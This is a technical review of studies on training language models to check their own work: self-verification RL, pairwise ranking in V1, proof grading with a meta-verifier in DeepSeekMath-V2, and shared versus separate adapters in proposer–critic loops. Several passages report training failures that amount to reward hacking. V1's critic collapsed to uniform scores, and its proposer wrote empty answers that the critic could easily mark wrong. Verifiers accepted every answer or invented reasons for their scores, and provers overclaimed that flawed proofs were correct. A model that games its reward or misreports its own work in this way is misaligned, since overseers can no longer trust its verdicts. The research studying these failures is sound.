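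### How an answer becomes a verification example

The models are instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training problems are from DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. At each step of verification training:

- the current model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems, or 1,024 in total;
- a program compares each final answer with the known one and labels it right or wrong;
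- the software discards answers that are malformed, too long or lack a single final result, and drops any problem that the model got wrong all eight times;
- from the rest, it picks 128 answers to a variety of problems, half of them right and half wrong;
- the model judges each of these answers eight times, and earns a reward whenever its verdict matches the label.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the eight verdicts on an answer with one another, much as SPOC's RLOO variant compares solutions. If all eight agree, none is better than average, so the model learns only from answers that it judges inconsistently.

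As in SPOC, balancing right and wrong answers stops the model from favouring the more common verdict. Here that verdict would be "wrong" early in training and "right" later, once the model solves most problems.

### Solving practice and checking practice

Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems did not make it better at judging its own answers, even on the same task, while training it to check did. The researchers show this only as a pair of curves, but they give figures for judging solutions by another model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts:

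| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The results for the two smaller models fit the claim that learning to solve problems better doesn't make a model better at checking answers. The results for the largest model don't, because training it to solve problems improved its verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained by training it to check answers. The researchers don't report false acceptances and false rejections separately.

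For the model's own answers, the closest thing to a printed score comes from voting. The 1.5-billion-parameter model sampled 32 answers to each problem, and the researchers compared a plain majority vote with one that also used the model's verdicts. Each cell gives accuracy without and with the verdicts:

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.2 → 52.4 | 22.4 → 22.3 | 14.3 → 10.7 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
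| to solve | 54.2 → 53.0 | 23.4 → 23.6 | 15.8 → 13.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| to check | 55.2 → 56.4 | 25.8 → 27.2 | 16.2 → 16.2 | 3.3 → 6.7 |

Only the model trained to check its own answers benefited consistently from its verdicts, and the benefit was small, at six problems on MATH-500 and one on AIME.

The more surprising result is that training on verdicts alone produced about as good a solver as training on solutions. The next table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. It includes three ways of combining the two kinds of training:

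| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| checking only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| 400 steps of checking, then 600 of solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| alternating phases | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

In the alternating version, the model switches between training on solving for a fixed number of steps and training on judging the answers it wrote during those steps. This beats solving-only training by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, though, training only on judging did just as well on average.

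The solving-only baseline may be weak. Training only on solving brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 53.7% on MATH-500. In the PAG experiments, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size started at 53.2% and reached 61.6% after ordinary training on solving. The two studies used different data and settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model trained on checking matched one that had learned little from training on solving.

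Practice at checking answers might help the model learn to solve problems. In the paper's notation, the critic receives the problem and the answer but not the reasoning behind it. If the prompts follow this notation, the model often has to solve the problem again to judge the answer, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards good solving.

Models trained to check also wrote much shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens after training to check, against 4,458 after training to solve. The researchers think training to check taught it to review its work only when something looked wrong. They cite a test in which GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the model trained to check recovered from them more often than the one trained to solve. But the solutions may have stayed short simply because verification training never rewards long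 ones.

All these experiments are on mathematics, with models of at most 7 billion parameters.

### Solving again, or checking without solving

A critic that solves the problem again makes different errors from one that checks the answer without re-solving it. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this difference. Like SPOC, their system alternates solutions and verifications in one response. It needs example verifications to start from, but the existing models they prompted for these usually solved the problem again and compared the two results, which they call problem-solving verification. To get the alternative, confirmative verification, they told the model to check the answer without re-solving the problem. With an equation, for example, a critic could substitute the answer back in.

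These are the percentages of correct verdicts on MATH-500:

| Model | Method | All verdicts | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | solving again | 80.1 | 87.3 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | without solving | 65.7 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | solving again | 73.3 | 90.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | without solving | 58.3 | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | solving again | 77.3 | 91.2 | 56.7 |
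| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | without solving | 61.6 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

A model that solves the problem again has higher overall accuracy but misses more wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math has a false acceptance rate of 43% when it solves the problem again and 32% when it doesn't, and its false rejection rates are 9% and 17% respectively. Ma and colleagues suspect that the first solution still influences the model when it solves the problem again, so it tends to agree with that solution.

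They chose confirmative verification, which checks an answer without solving the problem again, because its verdicts are more balanced, but the case for that choice is not strong. Suppose Qwen2.5-Math answers 100 problems and gets 80 right. At the rates in the table, confirmative verification would catch about two more wrong answers than solving again, but it would also reject about seven more right ones. The average of the last two columns is nearly the same for both methods on two of the three models, and solving again does better on Qwen2. Switching methods therefore has much the same effect as changing the threshold for rejecting an answer.

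Each overall figure for checking without solving is lower than both figures beside it. An average over first answers alone would lie between those two, so the overall figures presumably include verdicts on later attempts, and those verdicts must have been much worse. This matters for a system that keeps trying until an answer passes verification.

Each training example contains up to three wrong solutions generated by the model itself, followed by a correct one. The loss is computed on every verification but only on the last solution. Fine-tuning on 3,111 such examples raised Qwen2.5-Math from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH-500. However, this was a raw base model, and fine-tuning it on the same number of solutions from QwQ, a larger reasoning model, brought it to 80.2%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores 83.2%. Llama 3.1 8B, which was already instruction-tuned, gained only 1.6 points from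 this fine-tuning stage and another 5.4 from reinforcement learning.

For that second stage, Ma and colleagues compared a reward for every message with a single reward for the last solution. The single reward gave similar average accuracy, 2.1 and 0.4 points higher on two models and 0.1 points lower on the third. It also improved detection of wrong answers. In PAG, however, rewarding only the last message had taught the verifier to accept every answer. Ma and colleagues' method, S2R, penalises drift from the starting model and PAG does not, which may explain the different outcomes.

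### Comparing two solutions

A critic that scores answers one at a time needs a consistent sense of what each score means. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) instead show the model two of its own solutions to the same problem and ask it to score both. In one programming example, the model had written 16 solutions, four of them correct. When it scored them separately, it gave 12 full marks, and the one selected was too slow to pass the tests. When it compared them in pairs, the faster method stood out, and the model ranked a correct solution first.

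Comparison may be easier because the critic can concentrate on where two solutions differ. If they give different answers to a problem with a single correct one, at least one must be wrong, and the point where they diverge is a good place to look for the error. The drawback is that a ranking always puts some candidate first, even when every candidate is wrong.

Comparing all pairs of 16 solutions would take 120 calls to the model. V1 uses 16, 32 or 48. It first makes sure that every solution takes part in a minimum number of comparisons, then mostly pairs solutions with similar records, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does. Each solution's standing is its weighted share of wins:

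μᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores out of 10 that the model gives the two solutions, and v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The small constant τ gives ties some weight. Suppose a solution beats one opponent 9 to 3 and loses to another 6 to 7. The weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its standing is 6/7, or about 0.86. An unweighted count would give 0.5.

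Even without any special training, the ranking picked better solutions than separate scores did. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the selected solution:

| Model and benchmark | Scored separately | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, CodeContests (programming) | 66.1 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, CodeContests | 39.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Lite (real software bugs) | 28.3 | 33.3 |

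Pairwise ranking can use more calls than separate scoring, but it was also more accurate when both used the same number. With 64 calls, including those that wrote the solutions, Qwen3-4B solved about 45% of programming problems using pairwise ranking and 33% using separate scoring. On one benchmark, the model solved 72.5% of problems when pairs were chosen at random and 76.3% with the tournament, a difference of five problems out of 131.

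Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on both jobs at once, maximising

J(θ) = J_solve(θ) + λ · J_pair(θ)

A solution earns 1 if it passes all the tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. For a comparison, the critic gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1, and the target y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward is

r = ½ · Σ (1 − |v − y|), counting only scores within 0.2 of the target

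If the critic gives 0.9 to a correct solution and 0.3 to a wrong one, it gets a reward of 0.45 for the first and nothing for the second. Without the cut-off, a critic that can't tell right from wrong can give everything 0.5 and get the same average reward as it would by guessing confidently. Singh and colleagues found that training did collapse in this way.

Training also collapsed when the critic was given pairs of wrong solutions. The proposer started to write empty answers, which the critic could easily mark as wrong to earn reward. V1 therefore trains only on pairs with at least one correct solution. At test time, the critic still has to judge pairs in which both solutions are wrong. If only one of 16 solutions is correct, these make up 105 of the 120 possible pairs.

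Every model in the comparison had eight samples per problem during training. The baseline used all eight for solutions, while V1 used four for solutions and four for comparisons. V1's single answers still scored 2.9 and 2.7 points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests. These results are better evidence than the Qwen2.5 results that practice at checking answers helps a model solve problems, because the total number of samples was the same.

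V1 also beat a model trained and tested with separate scores by 6.5 to 7.3 points when selecting among 16 solutions. Its critic did worse on all three benchmarks when trained on solutions collected beforehand from the original model instead of on its current solutions.

### Grading proofs

A mathematical proof has no final answer for a program to check, and even when a problem does have one, a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read whole proofs. It lists the problems it finds, then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians provided the training labels by grading a sample of model-written proofs. The reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's.

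This reward doesn't stop a verifier from giving a bad proof the correct low score and inventing the reasons, as the SPOC verifier did in the problem about 2009. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, on those grades. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so an accurate score with invented reasons could earn nothing. The average mark for analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier awarded those marks, and the verifier had been trained to get high marks from it.

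The next problem was the prover. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore gave it a reward for honest grading:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Now s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score that the prover gives itself, and m the mark for the prover's written analysis. With m = 1 and the required format, the rewards are:

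| Verifier's score | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For any given proof, the prover earns the most reward by claiming the score the proof deserves. But a better proof always earns more than an accurate claim about a worse one, so the prover has no incentive to write a bad proof and label it as bad, which was the danger in one version of PAG. Its best strategy is to find and repair flaws before finishing. The prover still has no incentive to express slight doubt. If it estimates a 60% chance that a proof deserves a 1 and a 40% chance that it deserves a 0, claiming 1 earns the most on average.

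As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to grade, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no problem, it gets a 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human grading.

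The final model both writes and verifies proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, which makes 4,096 analyses. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
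| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of a fifth | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 points |

The best human score on that Putnam exam was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the others it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. This is strong evidence that a model can check its own work on hard problems, though the results cover only 24 problems and the method needs an enormous amount of computation.

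Repeated checks help most when their errors are independent. If each of 64 independent checks has a 90% chance of missing a certain flaw, all of them will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the model can't detect that kind of flaw at all, 64 checks are no better than one. Requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject good proofs. If each independent check wrongly rejects a good proof 1% of the time, that proof will pass all 64 only about half the time.

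### Taking away the outside labels

All of these training methods get their first labels from outside the model:

| System | What supplies the labels |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 trained to check | known answers to mathematics problems |
| V1 | tests for about 24,000 programming problems |
| S2R | known answers to mathematics problems |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | mathematicians' grades for proofs and for analyses, later extended automatically |

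Labels matter during training, but none of the trained critics needs them in use, and V1's ranking doesn't need them when it runs on an untrained model.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested self-evolving models on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from their statements. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight.

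A Gemma 3 model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each one 16 times. A solution counts as good if at least 60% of the verdicts are "correct" and bad if at least 60% are "incorrect". The software discards the rest. Other runs use thresholds of 50%, 70% and 80%. DPO, the method ReVISE uses, then trains the model on pairs of good and bad solutions. In a second version, the model also criticizes and revises its solutions, and each pair consists of a rejected solution and its accepted revision. For comparison, an "oracle" version uses the known answers to label solutions as good or bad.

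| Training | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| own verdicts, best threshold | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| own verdicts, with revision | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| known answers | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained almost 10 points when trained with its own verdicts, and six more when trained with known answers. Adding a second stage of training, on puzzles with four or five people, did not close the gap. The model reached 44.8% in that stage with its own verdicts and 53.3% with known answers. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, it reached 20.6% and 28.2%, respectively.

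The largest model is the exception, since revision brought it within a point of the oracle model. Qi and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to criticise and revise. But the oracle model learned only from first attempts, so combining known answers with revision might have done better. The smallest model gained nothing from revision because it broke about as many solutions as it fixed.

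Before training, the verifiers were poor. On a balanced sample of 100 solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model rejected 24 of the 50 right ones and accepted 21 of the 50 wrong ones. After one round of training, it rejected 19 right solutions and accepted 9 wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 55% to 72%. The training used pairs of solutions and no verdicts, so practice at solving improved checking. The small Qwen2.5 models did not show this transfer. Perhaps it depends on the task, since a critic of these puzzles can follow the same chain of deductions as a solver.

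Qi and colleagues also counted the puzzles that the model solved at least once in 32 tries. Over three rounds of training, accuracy on a single try rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share solved at least once rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The pattern was the same on MATH-500. The model had become more likely to give solutions it could already find, but it had not learned to solve many new problems.

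The gains were smaller still when the training data was broader. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on its own verdicts on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions without checkable answers. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on word problems with tables, and fell by 0.2 on GSM8K. Doubling the training set to 40,000 examples produced little further gain and lowered two of the scores. Qi and colleagues suspect that the verifier can't separate sound reasoning from plausible mistakes on open-ended questions, but they couldn't test this without known answers.

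Training with outside labels seems to carry over better to new subjects. After S2R's training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math rose from 61.1% to 90.8% on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step general-knowledge questions, and from 37.9% to 61.6% on logic problems. Part of the gain again comes from starting with a raw base model, since Qwen's instruction-tuned version scores 81.2% and 61.6% on the same tests. Because these scores measure the answers, we can't tell from them whether the model had become a better critic outside mathematics.

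## Shared or separate weights: a controlled comparison

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained the same proposer–critic loop with shared and with separate weights. Both versions used the same frozen model, but one added a single adapter for both roles and the other added an adapter for each role.

### The loop and its controls

The critic returns a verdict and a written criticism, and the proposer revises its answer if the verdict is anything other than "correct". The proposer gets up to three turns on mathematics problems, with at most 5,120 tokens per turn, and two turns on programming problems.

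Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each training problem, they ran the whole loop eight times and trained with GRPO. Every output in a run, whichever role wrote it, gets a reward of 1 if the run's final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A wrong first attempt therefore gets full reward if a later turn corrects it. SPOC's Corr scheme and PAG instead reward each message for its own correctness.

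The training problems came from DAPO-Math-17K and from DeepCoder, a set of programming problems with tests. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,412 mathematics and 1,000 programming problems kept out of training.

The first control is the same model trained alone to solve problems in one response, and scored on one response. The second puts that model's adapter into both roles of the loop without further training. It shows what the loop adds to a good solver that was never trained to work in it.

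### Separate adapters win on mathematics

The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| | Maths 0.6B | Maths 1.7B | Maths 4B | Code 0.6B | Code 1.7B | Code 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained loop | 11.3 | 28.7 | 48.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Model trained alone, one response | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 | 11.8 | 19.4 | 33.3 |
| Model trained alone, in both roles | 32.8 | 48.4 | 71.9 | 11.3 | 19.6 | 39.3 |
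| Loop trained with a shared adapter | 29.5 | 50.5 | 65.8 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 38.1 |
| Loop trained with separate adapters | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 30.3 |

On mathematics, the loop with separate adapters beats one response from the model trained alone by 8.2, 7.6 and 8.6 points (before rounding). The loop with a shared adapter differs from that single response by −1.9, +0.6 and −0.8 points, all within the two points that Zeng and colleagues treat as a tie. At 4 billion parameters, the shared-adapter loop scores 6.1 points lower than the model trained alone does when it fills both roles.

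On code, separate adapters help the two smaller models, but at 4 billion parameters they score 3.0 points below a single response. The shared adapter scores 7.8 points above them at that size, mostly because its run lasted longer. The run with separate adapters stopped at step 160, while the shared adapter reached its best score at step 230. Over the steps both runs completed, the shared adapter led by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. Neither setup beat the model trained alone and placed in both roles.

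The mathematics advantage also depends on when training stops. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint in the first 300 steps. At 1.7 billion parameters, separate adapters led the shared one by 7.1 points when each was at its peak, but by step 370 their accuracy had fallen and the lead had shrunk to 2.0 points.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled either. Two adapters have twice as many trainable parameters as one of the same size, and together they took more optimiser steps. For the smallest model on mathematics, they averaged 5.3 optimiser steps per training step, compared with 3.8 for the single adapter. The researchers ran each combination once and chose the best checkpoint using the same problems they scored it on. Even so, leads of 7 to 10 points on mathematics at all three model sizes are hard to attribute to chance.

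### A critic that checks whether the answer is finished

The mathematics gains might suggest that a critic with its own adapter learned to find mistakes, but it mostly learned to send back answers that had run into the token limit. The table shows its first verdicts near the end of training:

| Critic | Unfinished answers sent back | Finished wrong answers sent back | Finished right answers accepted |
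|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 0 of 49 | 22 of 987 | 376 of 376 |
| 1.7B, shared adapter | 686 of 714 | 12 of 145 | 515 of 544 |
| 1.7B, separate adapters | 683 of 756 | 2 of 99 | 550 of 550 |
| 4B, untrained | 52 of 52 | 464 of 692 | 531 of 668 |
| 4B, shared adapter | 370 of 373 | 115 of 200 | 362 of 836 |
| 4B, separate adapters | 837 of 837 | 1 of 11 | 543 of 548 |

With separate adapters, the 1.7-billion-parameter critic accepted 97 of the 99 finished wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 98%. The larger critic initially rejected two-thirds of finished wrong answers but lost that ability during training. With a shared adapter, the larger critic kept more of that ability but also rejected more than half of the right answers.

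Losing this ability did the loop very little harm. In the untrained 4-billion-parameter loop, revision corrected 41 of the finished wrong answers but made 37 right ones wrong, a net gain of four problems in 1,412. A reward for the final answer gives a critic almost no reason to keep making objections that don't improve that answer. With separate adapters, the critic was already rejecting only 15% of finished wrong answers by step 90, when 227 still remained.

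The number of such answers then fell to 11 because the proposer had changed too. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter proposer finished 96% of its first attempts, and 49% of the finished ones were right. After training with its own adapter, it finished only 40%, and 98% of those were right. On the rest, it kept working until it reached the token limit, the critic sent the attempt back, and the proposer completed it in a later turn. It solved 503 of the 838 problems that it had failed to finish at first. Finishing within the limit had become a signal of the proposer's confidence. Since retries don't reduce the reward, the proposer could use up to 3 × 5,120 = 15,360 tokens on a hard problem.

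The critic played a different role in the smallest model, where it acted as a second solver. In 344 of the 408 problems that the loop recovered, the critic stated the right answer before the proposer did.

### What a retry rule or a longer answer recovers

If the critic mainly detects unfinished answers, a simple program should be able to replace it. Zeng and colleagues tested this by replacing the critic with a fixed rule that lets the proposer continue whenever it reaches the length limit. They also gave the model trained alone the same retries, a longer limit, or three samples and a majority vote. The last column gives the average number of tokens generated per problem.

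| System | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Tokens, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained alone, one response | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 | 2,900 |
| … with retries when cut off | 33.3 | 55.9 | 73.3 | 3,400 |
| … with a 15,360-token limit | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 | 3,600 |
| … with a vote among three samples | 36.9 | 57.8 | 74.0 | 8,800 |
| Separate adapters, full loop | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 | 7,600 |
| … retries when cut off, no critic | 34.3 | 60.4 | 74.9 | 7,100 |
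| … critic's text kept, always three attempts | 38.3 | 58.3 | 75.6 | 9,100 |

For the largest model, retries alone recover 6.7 of the 8.6 points. A longer limit recovers all 8.6 and uses fewer than half the tokens of the full loop. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, retries recover 6.0 points and the longer limit recovers 6.5. Only the smallest model clearly benefits from its critic. It loses 5.2 points without one, probably because the critic often supplies the answer.

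The verdict contributes even less to accuracy than the critic's text does. In the last row, the program ignores every verdict and always asks for three attempts, yet accuracy stays within about a point of the full loop. The verdict mainly saves tokens by stopping the loop early.

The retry rule also helps show that most of the advantage of separate adapters comes from the proposer. With no critic in either system, the proposer with its own adapter solves 34.3%, 60.4% and 74.9% of the problems, while the proposer from the shared version solves 26.6%, 50.6% and 65.5%. These gaps of 8 to 10 points are about as large as those between the full loops.

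However, the proposer with its own adapter does worse on the first attempt at 4 billion parameters, getting 40% right against 61% for the shared version. Later turns add 35.5 points with separate adapters and 7.5 with the shared one. With its own adapter, the proposer specialised in working with retries and became worse at answering in a single turn.

### Why the shared adapter learned slowly

Zeng and colleagues set no λ, the critic's weight in the joint loss, but their training code implied one. It averages the loss over the tokens of each output, then averages over outputs. For one 100-token verdict and one 4,000-token solution, the loss is

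L = ½ · [(1/100) · Σ (verdict token losses) + (1/4,000) · Σ (solution token losses)]

The verdict as a whole counts as much as the solution, so each of its tokens has 40 times the weight:

| | Verdict (100 tokens) | Solution (4,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per token, averaging within each output | 1/200 | 1/8,000 |
| Total weight, averaging within each output | 50% | 50% |
| Total weight, averaging over all tokens together | 2.4% | 97.6% |

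The critic's influence on the weights can exceed 50%. Training moves the weights along the gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and every token contributes to it. These contributions partly cancel when averaged, and they cancel more when the average covers more tokens. In an idealised case where the contributions are independent and equally large, the average over the verdict is √40 ≈ 6.3 times as large as the average over the solution. The verdict would then account for 86% of the combined gradient size.

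The measurements show a similar imbalance. In the shared 1.7-billion-parameter loop on mathematics, the critic's outputs averaged 1,080 tokens and the proposer's 3,331. The critic accounted for 79% to 95% of the combined gradient size, where equal contributions would give 50%. The idealised calculation predicts only 64% for these lengths, so length can't be the whole explanation. But when the researchers averaged over all tokens together in the mathematics runs they examined, the critic's share fell to about 50% or below. The shares were much more even on code, where the two roles' outputs are closer in length, with the critic at 52% to 62% in the smallest model's loop.

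With separate adapters, even a large critic gradient can't move the proposer's adapter. The usual optimiser, AdamW, also adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, so a proposer with its own adapter can take full-sized steps even if its gradients are small. In a shared adapter, the critic's gradients largely determine this adjustment. The shared adapter learned slowly even though, in the mathematics loops, it moved 13% to 32% further per training step than the faster of the two separate adapters, because it moved largely in directions that helped the critic.

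To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each output's loss by its role's average length. They did this only for a different workflow, in which three copies of the proposer answer independently and an aggregator, much like a judge, selects or combines their answers. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics:

| Version | Best accuracy | Step of best accuracy | Change by the last checkpoint |
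|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 48.6 | 400 | −0.9 |
| Shared adapter, reweighted by length | 49.2 | 190 | −14.5 |
| Separate adapters | 50.9 | 190 | −10.2 |

Reweighting made the shared adapter learn about twice as fast, reaching 90% of the gain used for comparison at step 136 instead of step 281. It also made the shared adapter's accuracy fall steeply after the peak, as it did with the separate adapters. In this workflow, then, much of the apparent disadvantage of sharing came from how the code averaged the loss.

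But reweighting closed only 56% of the early gap between the shared-weight and separate-weight proposers, and 43% of the gap at the peak. Some of the rest may come from interference, where an update that improves one role makes the other worse. Reweighting can't remove interference because it only changes the size of each role's updates, which can still point in conflicting directions. No one repeated the experiment on the proposer–critic loop, so we don't know how much of that loop's gap reweighting would close.

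### Searching and answering with one adapter or two

A study of search gives a slightly different picture, with sharing ahead at first. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, divided question answering between a searcher, which collects documents, and a generator, which writes the answer. The generator is also a critic of the search, because in training it can decline to answer if it judges the documents insufficient. The two roles have different rewards:

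r(searcher) = s · (1 − v)

r(generator) = s · a + (1 − s) · v

Here s is 1 if the documents are sufficient, v is 1 if the generator declines to answer, and a is 1 if its answer is right. If the searcher finds sufficient documents and the generator answers wrongly, the searcher still receives 1 and the generator receives 0. If the documents are insufficient and the generator declines, the searcher receives 0 and the generator receives 1. Neither role is penalized for the other's mistake, whereas a single reward for the final answer would penalize both.

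Park and colleagues used one shared model in their main experiments to save computation, then compared shared and separate adapters on Qwen3-8B. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate adapters overtook it, kept widening their lead and finished with better results overall. The researchers suggest that training one role at first helps the other, then interferes with it as the roles specialise.

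This comparison matches the number of trainable parameters more closely than the proposer–critic experiment did, with one adapter of rank 64 (the rank sets an adapter's size) against two of rank 32. However, the two separate adapters had different learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the searcher and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the generator, which the researchers chose to keep training stable. A shared adapter has to use one rate for both roles, so some of the separate adapters' late advantage may come from tuning each role separately, though that is itself a benefit of separate adapters.

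### Near-ties and mixed results

*UnityMAS-O* includes a comparison in which sharing weights lowered performance only slightly. Its search workflow has five roles, which plan, search, summarise, update the notes and answer. One version trained a single 3-billion-parameter model for all five roles, and the other trained four separate models of that size, one of which handled both planning and answering. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, both versions started with an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of about 0.20. The shared model reached 0.522 after 1,400 steps, and the separate models reached 0.529 after 1,350. The shared model learned a little more slowly but had only a quarter of the parameters.

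The rewards may help explain why the gap was so small. The planner and the answering role were rewarded for the quality of their own answers, and the roles that searched and updated the notes were rewarded for the improvement made in their turn. In the voting workflow of Zeng and colleagues, rewarding each proposer for its own answer raised the best accuracy from 50.9% to 56.0% without any change to the adapters, a larger gain than separate adapters achieved over a shared one there.

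Two other methods for training several roles with GRPO also compare shared and separate weights. Zeng and colleagues report that in AT-GRPO (2025) the better choice depends on the task and the size of the model, which counts against a general rule in favour of separate weights. AT-GRPO gives each role its own reward as well as a team reward, and at each turn it samples several candidates and continues from the best one. Dr. MAS (2026) compares one shared model with a separate full model for each role, including a solver and a verifier on mathematics problems. It also gives every model the same number of optimiser steps, so a role that writes more outputs does not train faster.

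None of these roles gains from another's failure. Debate training, where the roles have opposed rewards, is a harder test of shared weights.

### Memory, cached text and tuning

Separate weights can mean two complete models or two small adapters, which need much less memory. These rough estimates for Qwen3-4B assume 2 bytes for each frozen parameter and 16 for each trained one (the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's state). They exclude the memory needed to generate text and process training examples.

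| Arrangement | Trained parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One fully trained model | 4.0 billion | 64 GB |
| Two fully trained models | 8.0 billion | 128 GB |
| Frozen model, one rank-64 adapter | 0.13 billion | 10 GB |
| Frozen model, two rank-64 adapters | 0.26 billion | 12 GB |

A second adapter adds about 2 GB of memory, while a second model adds 64 GB. Anyone who already trains with adapters therefore saves little memory by sharing one adapter between the roles. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the frozen model and the software that generates text took up most of the memory under both arrangements.

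Sharing has a clearer advantage when the critic reads the answer. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them. With shared weights, the critic can reuse everything stored for the problem and the solution if its own prompt or role token comes after them. A separate adapter that changes the layers producing the keys and values makes the stored results unusable, so the critic must reprocess the whole text. For a 4,000-token solution and Qwen3-4B, that means recomputing about 0.6 GB of stored results. This is much faster than writing 4,000 tokens, since the model can process existing text in parallel, but the time adds up over many checks.

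The saving disappears if the critic's instructions come before the problem, because each stored result depends on all the text that precedes it. It also disappears if the program moves the answer to a new conversation, which is how Khullar and colleagues avoided inflated ratings for broken patches. A designer may therefore have to choose between a check that needs less computation and one that is less biased.

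Both arrangements need tuning. A shared adapter needs only one optimiser and one learning rate, but someone has to choose how much each role's loss counts; otherwise the code's default weighting applies. With separate adapters, the program has to send each output and each update to the right adapter, and each role may need its own learning rate.

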